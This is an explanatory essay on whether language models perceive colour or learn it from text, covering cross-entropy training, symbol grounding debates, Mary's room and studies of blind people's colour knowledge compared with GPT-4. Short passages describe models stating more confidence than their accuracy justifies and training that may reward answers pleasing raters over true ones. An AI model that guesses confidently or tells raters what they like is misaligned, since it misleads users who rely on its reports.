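# Whether language models perceive the world or learn from descriptions of it, and what this means for their overconfidence

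## The claim, and how a model learns from text

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. When enough of the training text contains sentences such as "the sea is blue", the model learns to answer "blue" when asked what colour the sea is. The answer is correct, but the model has never seen the sea. It has processed sentences written by people who have, and by people who were only repeating what others had told them.

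Researchers disagree about whether understanding colour takes sensory experience (the "embodied view") or whether the patterns in language may be enough (the "statistical view"). An experiment reported by Stanford (2025) tested how much of a person's grasp of colour comes from language and how much from the eyes. Researchers asked people and GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that had learned only from text, for the colour of the number three, of anger, and of the invented word "gricker". GPT-3.5 did surprisingly well using patterns in language alone, though the researchers doubted that such a model could ever fully match the way people think.

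People who say that a model "does not perceive blueness" often add that this is why models state false things so confidently. To judge either claim, we need to know something about what training does.

### From words to numbers

A network computes with numbers, so the first step is to cut the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Leiden is beautiful in summer", in which the common words stay whole and "Leiden" splits into "Lei" and "den". One widely used method starts from single characters, merges the pair that most often occurs side by side, and repeats this until the list reaches a set size. This keeps the list manageable, and rare names can still be built from smaller tokens. Each token's position in the list is arbitrary, so the position of "blue"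 has nothing to do with colour.

The network then replaces each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates. These numbers start out random, and training adjusts them so that words that appear in similar contexts get similar coordinates. "Coffee" and "tea" both occur near "drink", "sip" and "brew", so their embeddings lie close together. An older technique shows the idea more plainly by counting neighbouring words. In an example that van Duijn and colleagues use, "cherry" appears 442 times near "pie" and twice near "computer", and "strawberry" has a similar profile. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

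By the same logic, "blue" should end up near "green" and "grey", since writers put these words in the same places, and it should have ties to "sky" and "sea". These are all relations between words, and none of them are calculated from wavelengths of light.

A single fixed embedding would have trouble with a word like "blue", which can mean a color or sad. Modern models therefore use a mechanism called attention to update each token's embedding with information from the surrounding tokens, so "blue" gets different embeddings after "the sea is" and "she was feeling". After many layers of this, the network gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities, which are the model's forecast for the next token.

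In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the network makes such forecasts over a vast amount of text. SmolLM3, a small open model, trained on 11.2 trillion tokens. People don't have to label the text, because it already contains the token that follows each passage. The training program compares each forecast with the token that actually came next, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's parameters so that it would give that token a higher probability after the same text.

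### A worked example

The size of the nudge depends on the loss, a number that measures how bad the forecast was. For one token the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came. A probability of 1 costs nothing, and a probability near 0 costs a great deal. The average over the training text is the cross-entropy:

L = −Σ p(w) ln q(w)

Here p(w) is the share of cases in which the word w came next, and q(w) is the probability that the model gave it.

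Suppose the training text contains 100 sentences that begin "the sea is", of which 70 continue with "blue", 20 with "grey" and 10 with "green". We can compare a forecast that matches these shares with one that gives "blue" a probability above 70%.

| Next word | Sentences | Loss if the forecast is 0.7 / 0.2 / 0.1 | Loss if the forecast is 0.9 / 0.05 / 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 70 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
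| grey | 20 | 1.61 | 3.00 |
| green | 10 | 2.30 | 3.00 |
| Average over all 100 | | 0.80 | 0.97 |

The bolder forecast does better on the 70 "blue" sentences, but it loses more on the other 30 than it gains on those. A forecast that is too timid also does worse than the best possible loss of 0.80. For example, 0.5/0.3/0.2 has an average loss of about 0.89. The cross-entropy equals a fixed amount, set by how varied the text is, plus a penalty that is zero only when the forecast equals the observed shares.

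Training moves the forecast toward these shares in small corrections. Averaged over the 100 sentences, the correction to each word's score is proportional to the gap between its forecast probability and its share. If the forecast is 0.9 for "blue" and 0.05 each for "grey" and "green", the score for "blue" falls in proportion to 0.2, while the scores for "grey" and "green" rise in proportion to 0.15 and 0.05. The corrections average to zero when the forecast matches the shares, at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

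Pretraining therefore pulls the model's predictions towards how often people write each description. The sea's actual colour depends instead on the light, the depth and what is floating in the water. If the sea turned green overnight and nobody wrote about it, the training loss would not change. *Talking about truth with ChatGPT* (Freiberger, 2025) gives a harmful example of this mismatch. Many people believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and if that mistake is common enough in the training text, a model may repeat it, or give the right answer, Canberra, with too little confidence. Freiberger adds that any decent current model gets capitals right. Written frequencies also differ from the facts because people tend to leave out what everyone knows, which makes obvious facts underrepresented in text. Researchers call this reporting bias.

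The example simplifies by giving the model only the same three words of context in all 100 sentences, whereas a real model predicts from all the preceding text. After a paragraph about a November storm, the probability of "grey" will be much higher than 0.2, and a model that has learned this has learned something about when seas are grey, or at least about when writers call them grey. The loss also doesn't determine what the network has to build internally to predict well. A table of word counts would lower the loss, but an internal representation of weather and water might lower it further.

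### What happens after pretraining

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given the question "What colour is the sea?" it may well continue with another question, as if the text were a worksheet. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on pairs of prompts and good answers, still by next-token prediction. Then, typically, people compare or rate the model's answers, a second network learns to predict their judgments, and developers train the model to produce answers that the second network scores highly. For mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, the model may get a reward of +1 or −1 directly from that check.

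Once training rewards whole answers, the 70/20/10 split in the text no longer determines the model's probabilities. If raters preferred "The sea is blue" to "Often blue, sometimes grey", training would push the probability of the first answer from 0.7 towards 1, whether or not the model had ever received a picture of the sea.

Van Duijn and colleagues write that most frontier models are vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. In the common design, one network converts the image into lists of numbers, another translates those into the same kind of coordinates that the model uses for words, and the language network processes both together. The numbers from a photograph of the sea therefore depend on light that reached a camera. The leading systems can also search the web and run programs while working on an answer. "Trained on text alone" is a fair description of GPT-3.5,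 but it no longer fully describes most leading models of 2026.

### Four things the remark can mean

"It does not perceive blueness" can mean that the model has no experience of seeing blue. It can also mean that the word "blue" in the model's output does not refer to anything in the world. A third reading is that some information about blue comes only through the senses, so the model lacks it. A fourth is that the model cannot check its statements against the world before it makes them.

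People easily confuse these four claims, partly because the word "grounding" covers most of them. Grounding is a connection between a word or internal state and the thing it is about, and there are several kinds. Any one of the four claims can be true while the other three are false, which is easier to see in people than in models.

An oceanographer who has been blind from birth has no experience of blue, even if she owns an instrument that reads out the spectrum of the water. Her word "blue" still refers to the colour, and she can use the instrument's measurements to check what she says about the sea.

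Reference can also fail on its own. In the nineteenth century, astronomers searched for Vulcan, a planet that was supposed to orbit closer to the Sun than Mercury. They had good eyesight and good telescopes, and they could check their claims, but the word "Vulcan" referred to nothing because there was no such planet.

Someone who has seen many blue things but never the water off a particular island lacks information about its exact shade, and no description will quite supply it. She can still talk about the water, and she can take a boat there and look.

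A sailor who has watched the sea all her life is now in a room without windows. The only thing stopping her from saying what colour the sea is this afternoon is that she can't check.

The claims about reference and experience are also separate for models. Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, sets out an argument that a model's words may refer even though it perceives nothing. Readers of her article can refer to her grandmother, though almost none of them has met her, because the name reached them from someone who had. A model that learns "red" from human writing may be able to refer to red in the same way, because the word reached it from people who have seen the color. If that argument works, the claim about reference is false, but the claim about experience may still be true. Pavlick also separates perception from communicative intent, the purpose a speaker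 has in speaking. Some critics say that models lack this as well, but giving a model a camera would not change whether it has communicative intent.

A model with a camera gets information that text leaves out, and it can check some of its statements. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) nonetheless holds that adding images narrows the grounding gap without closing it, because the model still only correlates pictures with descriptions and lacks the direct perceptual contact that people have with the world. This position on perceptual grounding is coherent, but giving the model more pictures could not refute it, and it leaves open what such a model can learn or verify.

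### The further claim about confidence

The second remark, about overconfidence, goes beyond all four. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a case for models that specialise in one domain, gives a clear version of it. It argues that more data and a larger model give more precise estimates of the patterns in text, but when a pattern is mistaken, the model grows more confident without coming closer to the truth. The paper limits this claim to standard pretraining and allows that tools might help. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* adds that a model without grounding cannot distinguish a plausible pattern from a true claim, so it might place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin if the prompt or the training text made that sequence likely.

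These arguments explain how a model can be wrong, but a model is overconfident only when its confidence is higher than its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. In the example of the sea, more data does not make the model overconfident. The estimated share of "blue" is 0.70, give or take about 0.05, with 100 sentences, and 0.70, give or take about 0.005, with 10,000. The estimate becomes more precise, but the forecast stays at 0.70. The forecast of 0.9 was overconfident, at least as a prediction of text, and the loss penalised it.

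The argument is stronger where most of the text repeats the same false claim. If 95 of 100 sentences named Sydney as Australia's capital, pretraining would push the model towards giving that wrong answer a probability of 0.95. But a person who had read only those sentences would be just as misled, and eyesight would help neither much, since nobody can see that Canberra is the capital by looking at it. A lack of perception also doesn't determine how sure to be, since the sailor in the windowless room can say "probably grey, but I can't see it from here".

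Language models are overconfident, though the extent is contested. According to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), every model in the original tests on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, stated more confidence than its accuracy justified. But in a talk that Freiberger describes, Sinead Williamson of Apple said that models are well calibrated on the whole. At least one rival explanation for overconfidence doesn't involve perception. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that training and testing reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty, as many exams do for students. If they are right, a model that could perceive the world would still give confident guesses when uncertain if it were graded the same way.

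## Whether a model's words can refer to things it has never met

When a model writes "the sea is salty", a reader takes the sentence to be about the sea. She might be supplying that connection herself, as she does when she sees a face in a cloud. Philosophers were asking how a machine's symbols could be about anything long before language models existed, and people in the current debate still rely on their examples.

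### A dictionary in an unknown language

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. The learner looks up 海, the character for "sea", and finds other characters, whose definitions lead her to still more characters. If she already speaks another language, the task is hard but perhaps possible. Codebreakers have managed something similar with ancient scripts because they could rely on a language they knew and on their experience of the world. Harnad thought the task impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language, because the definitions would lead her from one meaningless symbol to another without connecting any of them to things in the world.

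Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. A symbol system, in his sense, manipulates tokens by explicit rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes. He asked how the tokens' meaning could belong to the system itself and not only to the people who interpret them.

Harnad took one of his two examples from the philosopher John Searle, who in 1980 had imagined himself in a room, answering Chinese messages by following rules about which shapes to send out when certain shapes come in. The rules are so good that the people outside believe they are writing to a Chinese speaker, but Searle doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer following the same rules does nothing more than he does, so he concluded that it doesn't understand Chinese either. For Harnad, the messages have meaning only in the way a book does, because people can read them.

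Harnad proposed a solution that begins with the senses. A person forms internal copies of the patterns that things cast on her eyes, and she learns which features distinguish water from, say, ice. "Water" then becomes a name for whatever has those features. Once she has enough such names, she can learn others by description, so someone who has never left the mountains can learn the word "sea" from the description "salt water stretching to the horizon". Harnad suggested using neural networks to learn the features.

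Language models are neural networks, but this alone doesn't connect their words to things in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that a text-only network calculates its vectors, or lists of numbers, from text. It therefore seems to relate numbers only to other numbers, as older programs related symbols only to other symbols.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, turned the problem into an argument about language models. They imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and in time learns to predict how one castaway will reply to the other. Then it cuts the cable and sends the replies itself.

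The octopus handles small talk well. When the castaway sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!" Later a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, but the octopus can't help.

The octopus knows the sea better than either castaway. When one of them types "the sea is rough today", the octopus can feel the rough water, but the letters in the cable don't show that they are about that water. So a creature can perceive the sea and see the word "sea" every day without connecting the two. The octopus might find a clue if it noticed that "rough" mostly arrives on rough days, but a model that has only the text can't make that comparison because it doesn't feel the weather.

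The argument behind the story has three premises:

1. In training, a language model receives only form, which means the written marks themselves.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
3. No learner can work out that relation from form alone.

It follows that a language model cannot learn meaning.

### Does the model receive only form?

Bender and Koller use "language model" for any system trained only to predict strings of text, so the premise is true by definition. It also fits a base model trained only on text.

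The premise fits an assistant less well. In post-training, when a rater marks down "the sea is fresh water", the network gets a signal that depends on the sea, or at least on what the rater believes about it. The signal is limited, because it reaches the network as a number, and a number gives it no more direct contact with water than a word does. The premise doesn't apply at all to a model that takes images.

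### Does meaning lie outside language?

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I between the set E of expressions and the set I of communicative intents. M contains every pair (e, i) in which a speaker can use the expression e to convey the intent i. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. They also define a relation C ⊆ E × S, where S is the set of standing meanings. C pairs each expression with its standing meaning, the part that stays the same whoever is speaking. If a friend on the beach says "the sea is rough today", the standing meaning concerns waves, while her intent may be to stop you from swimming.

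A model could fall short on one of these relations but not the other. The octopus story combines four questions that have separate answers: whether "sea" refers to the sea, whether the speaker intends anything by it, whether the speaker is aware of what it is saying, and whether it could hold a conversation about bears. A newsreader can read out a sentence about the North Sea while thinking about lunch, and the sentence is still about the North Sea. So speakers don't need to be aware of what they are saying every time their words refer to something.

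In *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, Gubelmann (2024) traces the symbol grounding problem to the computational theory of mind, which treats thinking as the manipulation of symbols in an inner language. The problem is real for anyone who holds that theory, because they must explain where the inner symbols get their meaning. For a natural language such as English, he argues that the problem arises only if we assume questionable theories of meaning. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) also ties the need for grounded symbols to the assumption that cognition is computation over symbols.

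Gubelmann draws instead on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that meaning depends on the norms speakers follow. Someone who calls a place a sea and then denies that it contains water breaks a norm for using "sea". People who follow such norms leave patterns in their writing that a model can learn. Gubelmann therefore sees no limit in principle to how well models can do on linguistic tasks.

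This is a good reply to anyone who expects a model without grounding to write bad English, but it does less to show that the model's words refer to things. Gubelmann accepts that on Brandom's view the model still doesn't understand meaning. Some of the norms for using "sea" also concern things other than words. A lookout who shouts "open sea!" while the ship is heading for a beach has misused the phrase, and he would have to look at what is ahead of the ship to find out.

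### Can form alone teach the relation?

Bender and Koller expected the gap to show in models' behaviour. They gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Coelho Mollo and Millière note that later models often give plausible answers to such questions, so the prediction has held up badly. The questions were also not a clean test of reference, because many fluent English speakers couldn't design a coconut catapult.

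A good answer doesn't prove that the model's words refer, however. Searle's room also gave good answers.

In Bender and Koller's second example, a model is trained on a great deal of code in the programming language Java, with no compiler and no samples of what any program does. They take the meaning of a program to be the function from its inputs to its outputs, which the code alone doesn't display. Real training text does include some inputs paired with outputs, because programmers often write down what a program should return for a given input. But text can't pair the word "sea" with what it refers to, because the sea is physical water.

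Some critics think text could still fix reference through its structure. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of colour words. Red is more similar to orange than to green, and writers may use the words in a way that reflects this. If a model's embeddings were arranged like the things the words stand for, one could match words to things by comparing the two arrangements, without anybody pointing to the things. There is evidence of such arrangements inside models, at least for some kinds of words. But the comparison requires the things as well as the words. Until a camera or a person supplies them, the arrangement of the words might fit several sets of things equally well.

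A simpler objection to the premise is that people can refer to things they couldn't identify. Bender and Koller say that the octopus couldn't pick out a word's referent if someone showed it several objects. Most people couldn't pick out enriched uranium either, but as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, our statements about uranium are still about uranium. We got the word through other people, as Pavlick's readers got her grandmother's name. If models can get words in this way too, a model could inherit the relation from the people who wrote the text, without being able to work it out from form.

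### Five things called grounding

To say what such an inheritance would require, Coelho Mollo and Millière first separate five uses of the word "grounding".

| Kind of grounding | What "sea" is connected to |
|---|---|
| Referential | the sea itself |
| Sensorimotor | stored sights and sounds of the sea, and the movements of swimming |
| Relational | other words, such as "salt", "ship" and "lake" |
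| Communicative | the listener's understanding of which sea the speaker means |
| Epistemic | facts about seas in a database or other store of knowledge |

They argue that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question, and they reject his sensory solution because it doesn't explain reference. A stored image of the sea is also inside the head, so it can connect the word to the sea only if the image is already about the sea, and how it came to be about the sea still needs explaining.

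An early version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper describes an imaginary implant, the sensorigraph, which records everything a person sees, hears, feels and does. Scientists fit millions of people with it at birth and train a network to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would connect the word "sea" with the sound of surf and the cold of the water. But it would learn from other people's lives, just as a language model learns from other people's sentences, and would never have been in the sea. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that even the richest sensorimotor grounding doesn't guarantee reference, and that the lack of it doesn't rule reference out.

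### Information and history

Their own account comes from theories that philosophers developed for animals and people. In these theories, an internal state refers to something if it meets one condition about information and another about history.

The information condition requires a causal link that makes the state a sign of the thing, as smoke is a sign of fire. This link isn't enough to make the state a representation, because a representation must be capable of error, and a sign of this kind is not.

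The history condition allows for error. Hearts both pump blood and make noise, but pumping is their function, because animals have hearts today only as a result of earlier hearts pumping blood. Similarly, evolution kept certain cells in the visual part of the brain because they responded to edges. When such a cell fires and there is no edge, it fails at its function and so misrepresents. Learning can also create functions, by strengthening states that are useful for the information they carry.

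A language model can meet the information condition indirectly. For example, a sailor tastes sea water and writes that it is salty. Her sentence goes into the training text, and training adjusts the network so that some internal state varies with whether a passage is about salt water or fresh water. The chain from the sea to that state is long, but a schoolchild also learns about ancient Rome through a long chain of sources.

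Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on post-training to meet the history condition. If developers reward a model for accurate answers about seas, training strengthens the internal states that help produce those answers. These states help because they carry information about actual seas, so carrying that information becomes their function. If the model's output later states that the Baltic is saltier than the Atlantic, the model has misrepresented the Baltic.

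They make a more tentative case for pretraining. There are many more ways to describe a storm at sea than kinds of storm. A network that memorised descriptions would need far more parameters than one that represented the few facts behind them, so training to predict text may favour internal states that correspond to those facts. They find this most plausible in closed domains such as board games, where researchers have found internal states that correspond to the position on the board.

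On this account, cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's words to refer to things. In SayCan, a robot system, a language model breaks instructions into steps and a separate controller carries them out. The robot's successes and failures don't change the language model, so its words refer no better or worse than they did without the robot. Training a network on the results of its own movements, as developers now do with some robots, could add a new link to the world.

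### Objections

Grindrod objects that it would be odd for post-training to determine whether a model's words refer to anything, since it is a small part of the training process and base models were already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive output and reference are separate matters, because simple animals have states that represent things, while a complicated system might produce wonderful text without any such states.

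The reply is consistent, but it is hard to accept for anyone who thinks reference should make some difference to what a system can do. In one of their own thought experiments, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a network whose parameters, set at random, happen to match those of a fully trained model. It produces the same output as the trained model for every prompt, yet they accept that the trained model's words refer and the accidental copy's words don't, because the copy has no history.

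A more practical worry is that the people who rate the answers reward what they believe or what reads well, and few of them have checked facts such as the saltiness of the Baltic firsthand. If training favours answers that please raters, whether or not the answers are true, then the states it strengthens have the function of tracking what raters like. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to domains in which developers made factual accuracy a criterion.

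*Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* argues that when a robot learns to communicate, its programmers define success, so it is unclear whose success it is. The same objection applies to a language model trained on a rater's preferences. But people also set the goals when they train a guide dog, and we don't conclude that the dog's attention to traffic is only in the trainer's mind. The comparison is imperfect, since the dog could see traffic before anybody trained it.

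The theory may also be too generous. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader, commented under a 2026 summary of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper that engineers also tune simple controllers so that their internal states guide successful behaviour. If that is enough for reference, an oven's temperature control may refer to the heat in the oven. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this and treat reference as a modest achievement, because they don't claim that a model understands, knows or experiences anything. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees with them that referential grounding is the relevant kind and holds that the problem remains unsolved.

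### Harnad's answer

Harnad still holds that a model's words are grounded for us but not for the model, as he replied to Coelho Mollo and Millière in *Vector Grounding?* (2023). He accepts that people learn most words through other words, which he calls indirect grounding, but argues that not all grounding can be indirect. He and his colleagues found that a person with about 1,000 grounded words could learn all the others in a dictionary from definitions. She must ground those 1,000 directly, by learning to recognise the things they refer to and to do something with them.

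This is also how he explains what blind people know about the visible world. A blind woman who learns about the colour of the sea from a sighted friend can understand the description without borrowing the friend's experience, because she has grounded enough of its words in her own touch, hearing and movement.

*Language writ large* (Harnad, 2025) applies the point to ChatGPT by separating two versions of the Turing test, which a machine passes if people can't tell its performance from a person's. The verbal version tests only conversation, while the robotic version also tests what the machine can do in the physical world. Searle's argument works against the verbal version, because he could carry out the conversation program himself without understanding anything. But it fails against the robotic version, because following a program's rules wouldn't turn him into the robot.

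In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, a commentary on *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* from later in 2025, Harnad argued that models cheat on verbal tests. They pass by finding patterns in an enormous store of text written by people who had grounded their words, and Harnad thinks Turing would have dismissed this as using crib notes. Sensory input alone wouldn't ground a model's words, since Harnad also requires the ability to act on things and learn from mistakes. He accepts that people can learn from an ungrounded model. If our mountain dweller reads in a model's output that the sea is salt water stretching to the horizon, she can ground "sea" in words she already has, although the model has grounded none of them.

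Part of this dispute is about what "grounding" means. Harnad asks whether the model can recognise the sea and interact with it, which a text-only model cannot do. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether anything inside the model is about the sea. Harnad wrote that they were not discussing what he had meant by the term.

They disagree about whether every speaker needs a directly grounded vocabulary of her own. The uranium example doesn't settle this, because someone who has never met uranium has still handled metal and stones, and she built her idea of uranium on them. Every human speaker has a base like this, so examples about people can't show what happens to a speaker without one. If reference requires only a causal chain and a history of training for accuracy, some models probably meet that requirement for "sea", but if it requires the ability to find the sea, a model can't gain that ability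 by reading alone.

### False statements about the real sea

Even if the word "sea" in a model's output refers to the sea, the model can still produce the sentence "The sea is fresh water." That sentence is false because it is about the sea, which is salty. If the word referred to nothing, it would be hard to say what the error was. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that a model that sometimes hallucinates can have states that refer, because reference depends on the function of those states and not on a perfect record.

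Reference doesn't set a level of confidence either. Whether a model gives the claim that the Baltic is saltier than the Atlantic a probability of 0.95 or 0.05, its words refer to the same two bodies of water. The accidental copy has the same parameters as the trained model, so it gives every sentence the same probability. If the trained model is overconfident, the copy is overconfident to the same degree, even though on Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory only the trained model's words refer to anything.

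Harnad treats grounding as an ability, so gaining it could change what a model says. A robot that could taste the water might discover that it was wrong about the salt. The benefit would come from being able to check, which the sailor in the windowless room cannot do.

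## Knowing about colour and seeing colour

Someone who reads enough about the sea can learn why it looks blue. Water absorbs red light more strongly than blue light, so more of the blue comes back out. Forty years before ChatGPT, philosophers were asking what such a reader would still be missing if she had never seen blue.

### Mary in the black-and-white room

In papers from 1982 and 1986, the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, studying the world through black-and-white books and television. She learns everything that physics and brain science can tell her about colour, including which wavelengths reach the eye from a clear sky and how they lead a person to say "the sky is blue". Then she walks out and sees colours for the first time. Jackson thought it obvious that she learns what it is like to see them.

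He aimed the argument at physicalism, the view that all facts are physical facts:

1. Before she leaves the room, Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision.
2. When she first sees colour, she learns a fact she didn't know.
3. So some facts about colour vision are not physical.

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied that Mary gains an ability rather than a fact. She can now recognise blue when she sees it, remember it and imagine it, much as someone who has read every book on swimming gains an ability when she first stays afloat. Critics point out that people can see finer differences between shades than they can remember. Someone looking at an exact shade of turquoise knows what it is like while she looks, even if a minute later she couldn't pick it out from similar shades.

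Other philosophers hold that Mary learns an old fact in a new way. A reader may know that Constantinople fell in 1453 and still be surprised to hear that Istanbul did, although the city and the event are the same. Similarly, Mary already knew what happens in the brains of people who look at the sky, and now she can think about the same event in terms of how the sky looks. But the surprised reader also learns a new fact, that the city has two names, so Mary may also learn a new fact when she gains her new way of thinking.

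Daniel Dennett rejected the second premise. He argued that if Mary knew every physical fact, she would know how her own brain reacts to each colour, and nobody could fool her with a blue banana on her first day out. Jackson later gave up his conclusion.

*Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language* (2024) uses Mary to suggest that knowing facts may not be enough without experience. If Jackson was right about what she learns when she leaves the room, a model that has only read about blue lacks it too. But Mary's ignorance never shows in her answers to factual questions. Even in the room, she could work out the colour of the water off some island at noon from the depth, the sediment and the light. A model that gets the answer wrong is missing information she already had there. Her case therefore supports the claim that a model has no experience of blue, but not the claim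 that it lacks information about blue.

The thought experiment is also a poor guide to what a camera would add to a language model. For Jackson, the numbers from a camera would be more physical facts of the kind Mary already had. On the ability reply, a model that can pick out the blue photographs has gained part of what Mary gains, though perhaps not the ability to imagine colours. And Jackson could assume that Mary was capable of experience, but it is disputed whether a model is.

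*Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) argues that a model is worse off than Mary, because she can use her other experiences to build some understanding of colour. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, wrote that pink made her think of a baby's cheek or a southern breeze. A language model has never felt either, so it has no such experience to draw on. However, Keller could see until an illness at nineteen months, so her understanding of colour may not have come entirely from her other senses.

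### What people born blind know

Mary is imaginary, but some people have never seen colour. John Locke thought no explanation could make a blind person understand it. He suggested that someone blind might learn to say that marigolds are yellow, but believe that "yellow" named their texture.

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) recount in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* that even young blind children know that colours belong to physical things and that only the eyes can detect them. In their own experiment, 20 adults who had been blind from birth sorted cards with the names of 30 animals into piles, by one aspect of appearance at a time, and the researchers compared the piles with those of sighted people. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two groups sorted the animals in the same way, and 0 that their sortings were unrelated. It was 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for skin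 texture, but only 0.35 for colour.

Colour was also the easiest aspect for sighted people to put into words. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how consistently they used the same words, colour scored 0.47, texture 0.17 and shape 0.11. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have known colour best. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. A person who knows that a robin is a bird can work out that it has wings and feathers. This doesn't work for colour. Sighted people group pigs and flamingos together as pink, for example, but nothing else about the two animals suggests that they share a colour.

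*Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes a later study in which Judy Kim and other researchers asked 20 blind and 19 sighted adults for the colours of 54 objects. Half of the blind participants said that bananas were yellow, compared with nearly all of the sighted ones. But the two groups agreed about which things come in a standard colour. Both expected two strawberries or two stop signs to be the same colour, and thought two books were less likely to match.

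The researchers then asked about invented objects. Participants imagined a remote island whose people used green gems called Enlys for power and yellow devices called Kanpas for spraying chemicals around the home. After hearing about one object, they judged how likely the next one of its kind was to have the same colour. The blind and sighted groups again made similar judgments, so they must have been applying a general idea of why things have the colours they do. When the researchers asked directly for reasons, about half of each group said that the colours of things like stop signs were a matter of convention, and a quarter said that the colour made the object easier to see.

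A person with a good theory of colour can still get an object's colour wrong. Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) reports that one blind participant said polar bears were black, explaining that black would absorb heat. In the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), Marina Bedny, the study's senior researcher, said that talking to people conveys a deep understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary colour facts, which is the opposite of Locke's view.

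Blind people also share some of the finer associations with colour. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from an early age judged red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, though less strongly. *Redder reds, redder purples, but not redder blues* (Bedny and Kim) found that 20 blind and 15 sighted adults had a similar sense of when it sounds natural to call one thing "redder" than another.

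Language is the obvious source for such associations, and van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan (2021), in *How do blind people know that blue is cold?*, checked whether it contains them. They used ratings from 12 blind and 20 sighted people, who had placed nine colours on 17 scales such as cold to hot and calm to angry. The researchers calculated each colour's place on the same scales from word embeddings. For blue on the cold–hot scale, the formula is

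score = cos(**hot** − **cold**, **blue**)

where each bold word stands for its embedding. Subtracting "cold" from "hot" gives a direction that runs from one to the other, and the cosine measures how far "blue" points that way. A rise of one standard deviation in the score went with a rise of 0.68 standard deviations in sighted people's ratings and 0.46 in blind people's. Embeddings from fiction did better than those from a collection of web text about ten times as large. Novels may be a good source because their characters turn blue with cold and red with anger.

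The associations are therefore available in text, but this doesn't prove that people learn them by reading. When van Paridon and colleagues tested 100 sighted students, the associations of those who read more fiction didn't match the embeddings any more closely. The students may have shared too much language and culture for extra reading to make a difference.

### How many colours does a fairy-tale book have?

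Hauptman, Keil and colleagues compared blind people directly with a language model in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*. They asked 19 adults blind from birth and 59 sighted adults to guess how many colours each of 60 objects would have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape. Many colours would help one object in each pair serve its purpose, but would be useless or distracting on the other. For example, fruit candies were paired with mild painkillers, and a book of fairy tales with an instruction manual.

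The researchers put the same questions to gpt-4-0613, a text-only version of OpenAI's GPT-4 from June 2023. The table gives the correlations between the guesses. The first column of numbers averages the results of individual participants, and the second compares whole groups on the difference between the two objects in a pair.

| Who is compared | All 60 objects | Differences within the 30 pairs |
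|---|---|---|
| Sighted people with other sighted people | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Blind people with sighted people | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Blind people with GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Sighted people with GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.23 (not statistically significant) |

Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave more colours to the objects that benefit from them, and by a similar margin. Sighted people agreed with one another most, probably because they could remember actual books and sweets. GPT-4 agreed with people less than they agreed among themselves, but the comparison may be slightly unfair because the sighted standard was an average over 40 people, which smooths out individual oddities, and the paper describes no such averaging for GPT-4. In one of its large oddities, GPT-4 rated tape for scrapbooking almost five standard deviations above its average for colourfulness, while sighted people rated the tape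 below theirs.

Hauptman and colleagues take the right-hand column as a sign that blind people and GPT-4 learn about colourfulness in partly different ways, because only the blind people's answers also correlated with those of sighted people. The 0.60 correlation between GPT-4's answers and blind people's is at least as interesting. GPT-4 agreed better with people who had never seen the objects than with people who had, as one would expect if GPT-4 and blind people both get much of their knowledge from language.

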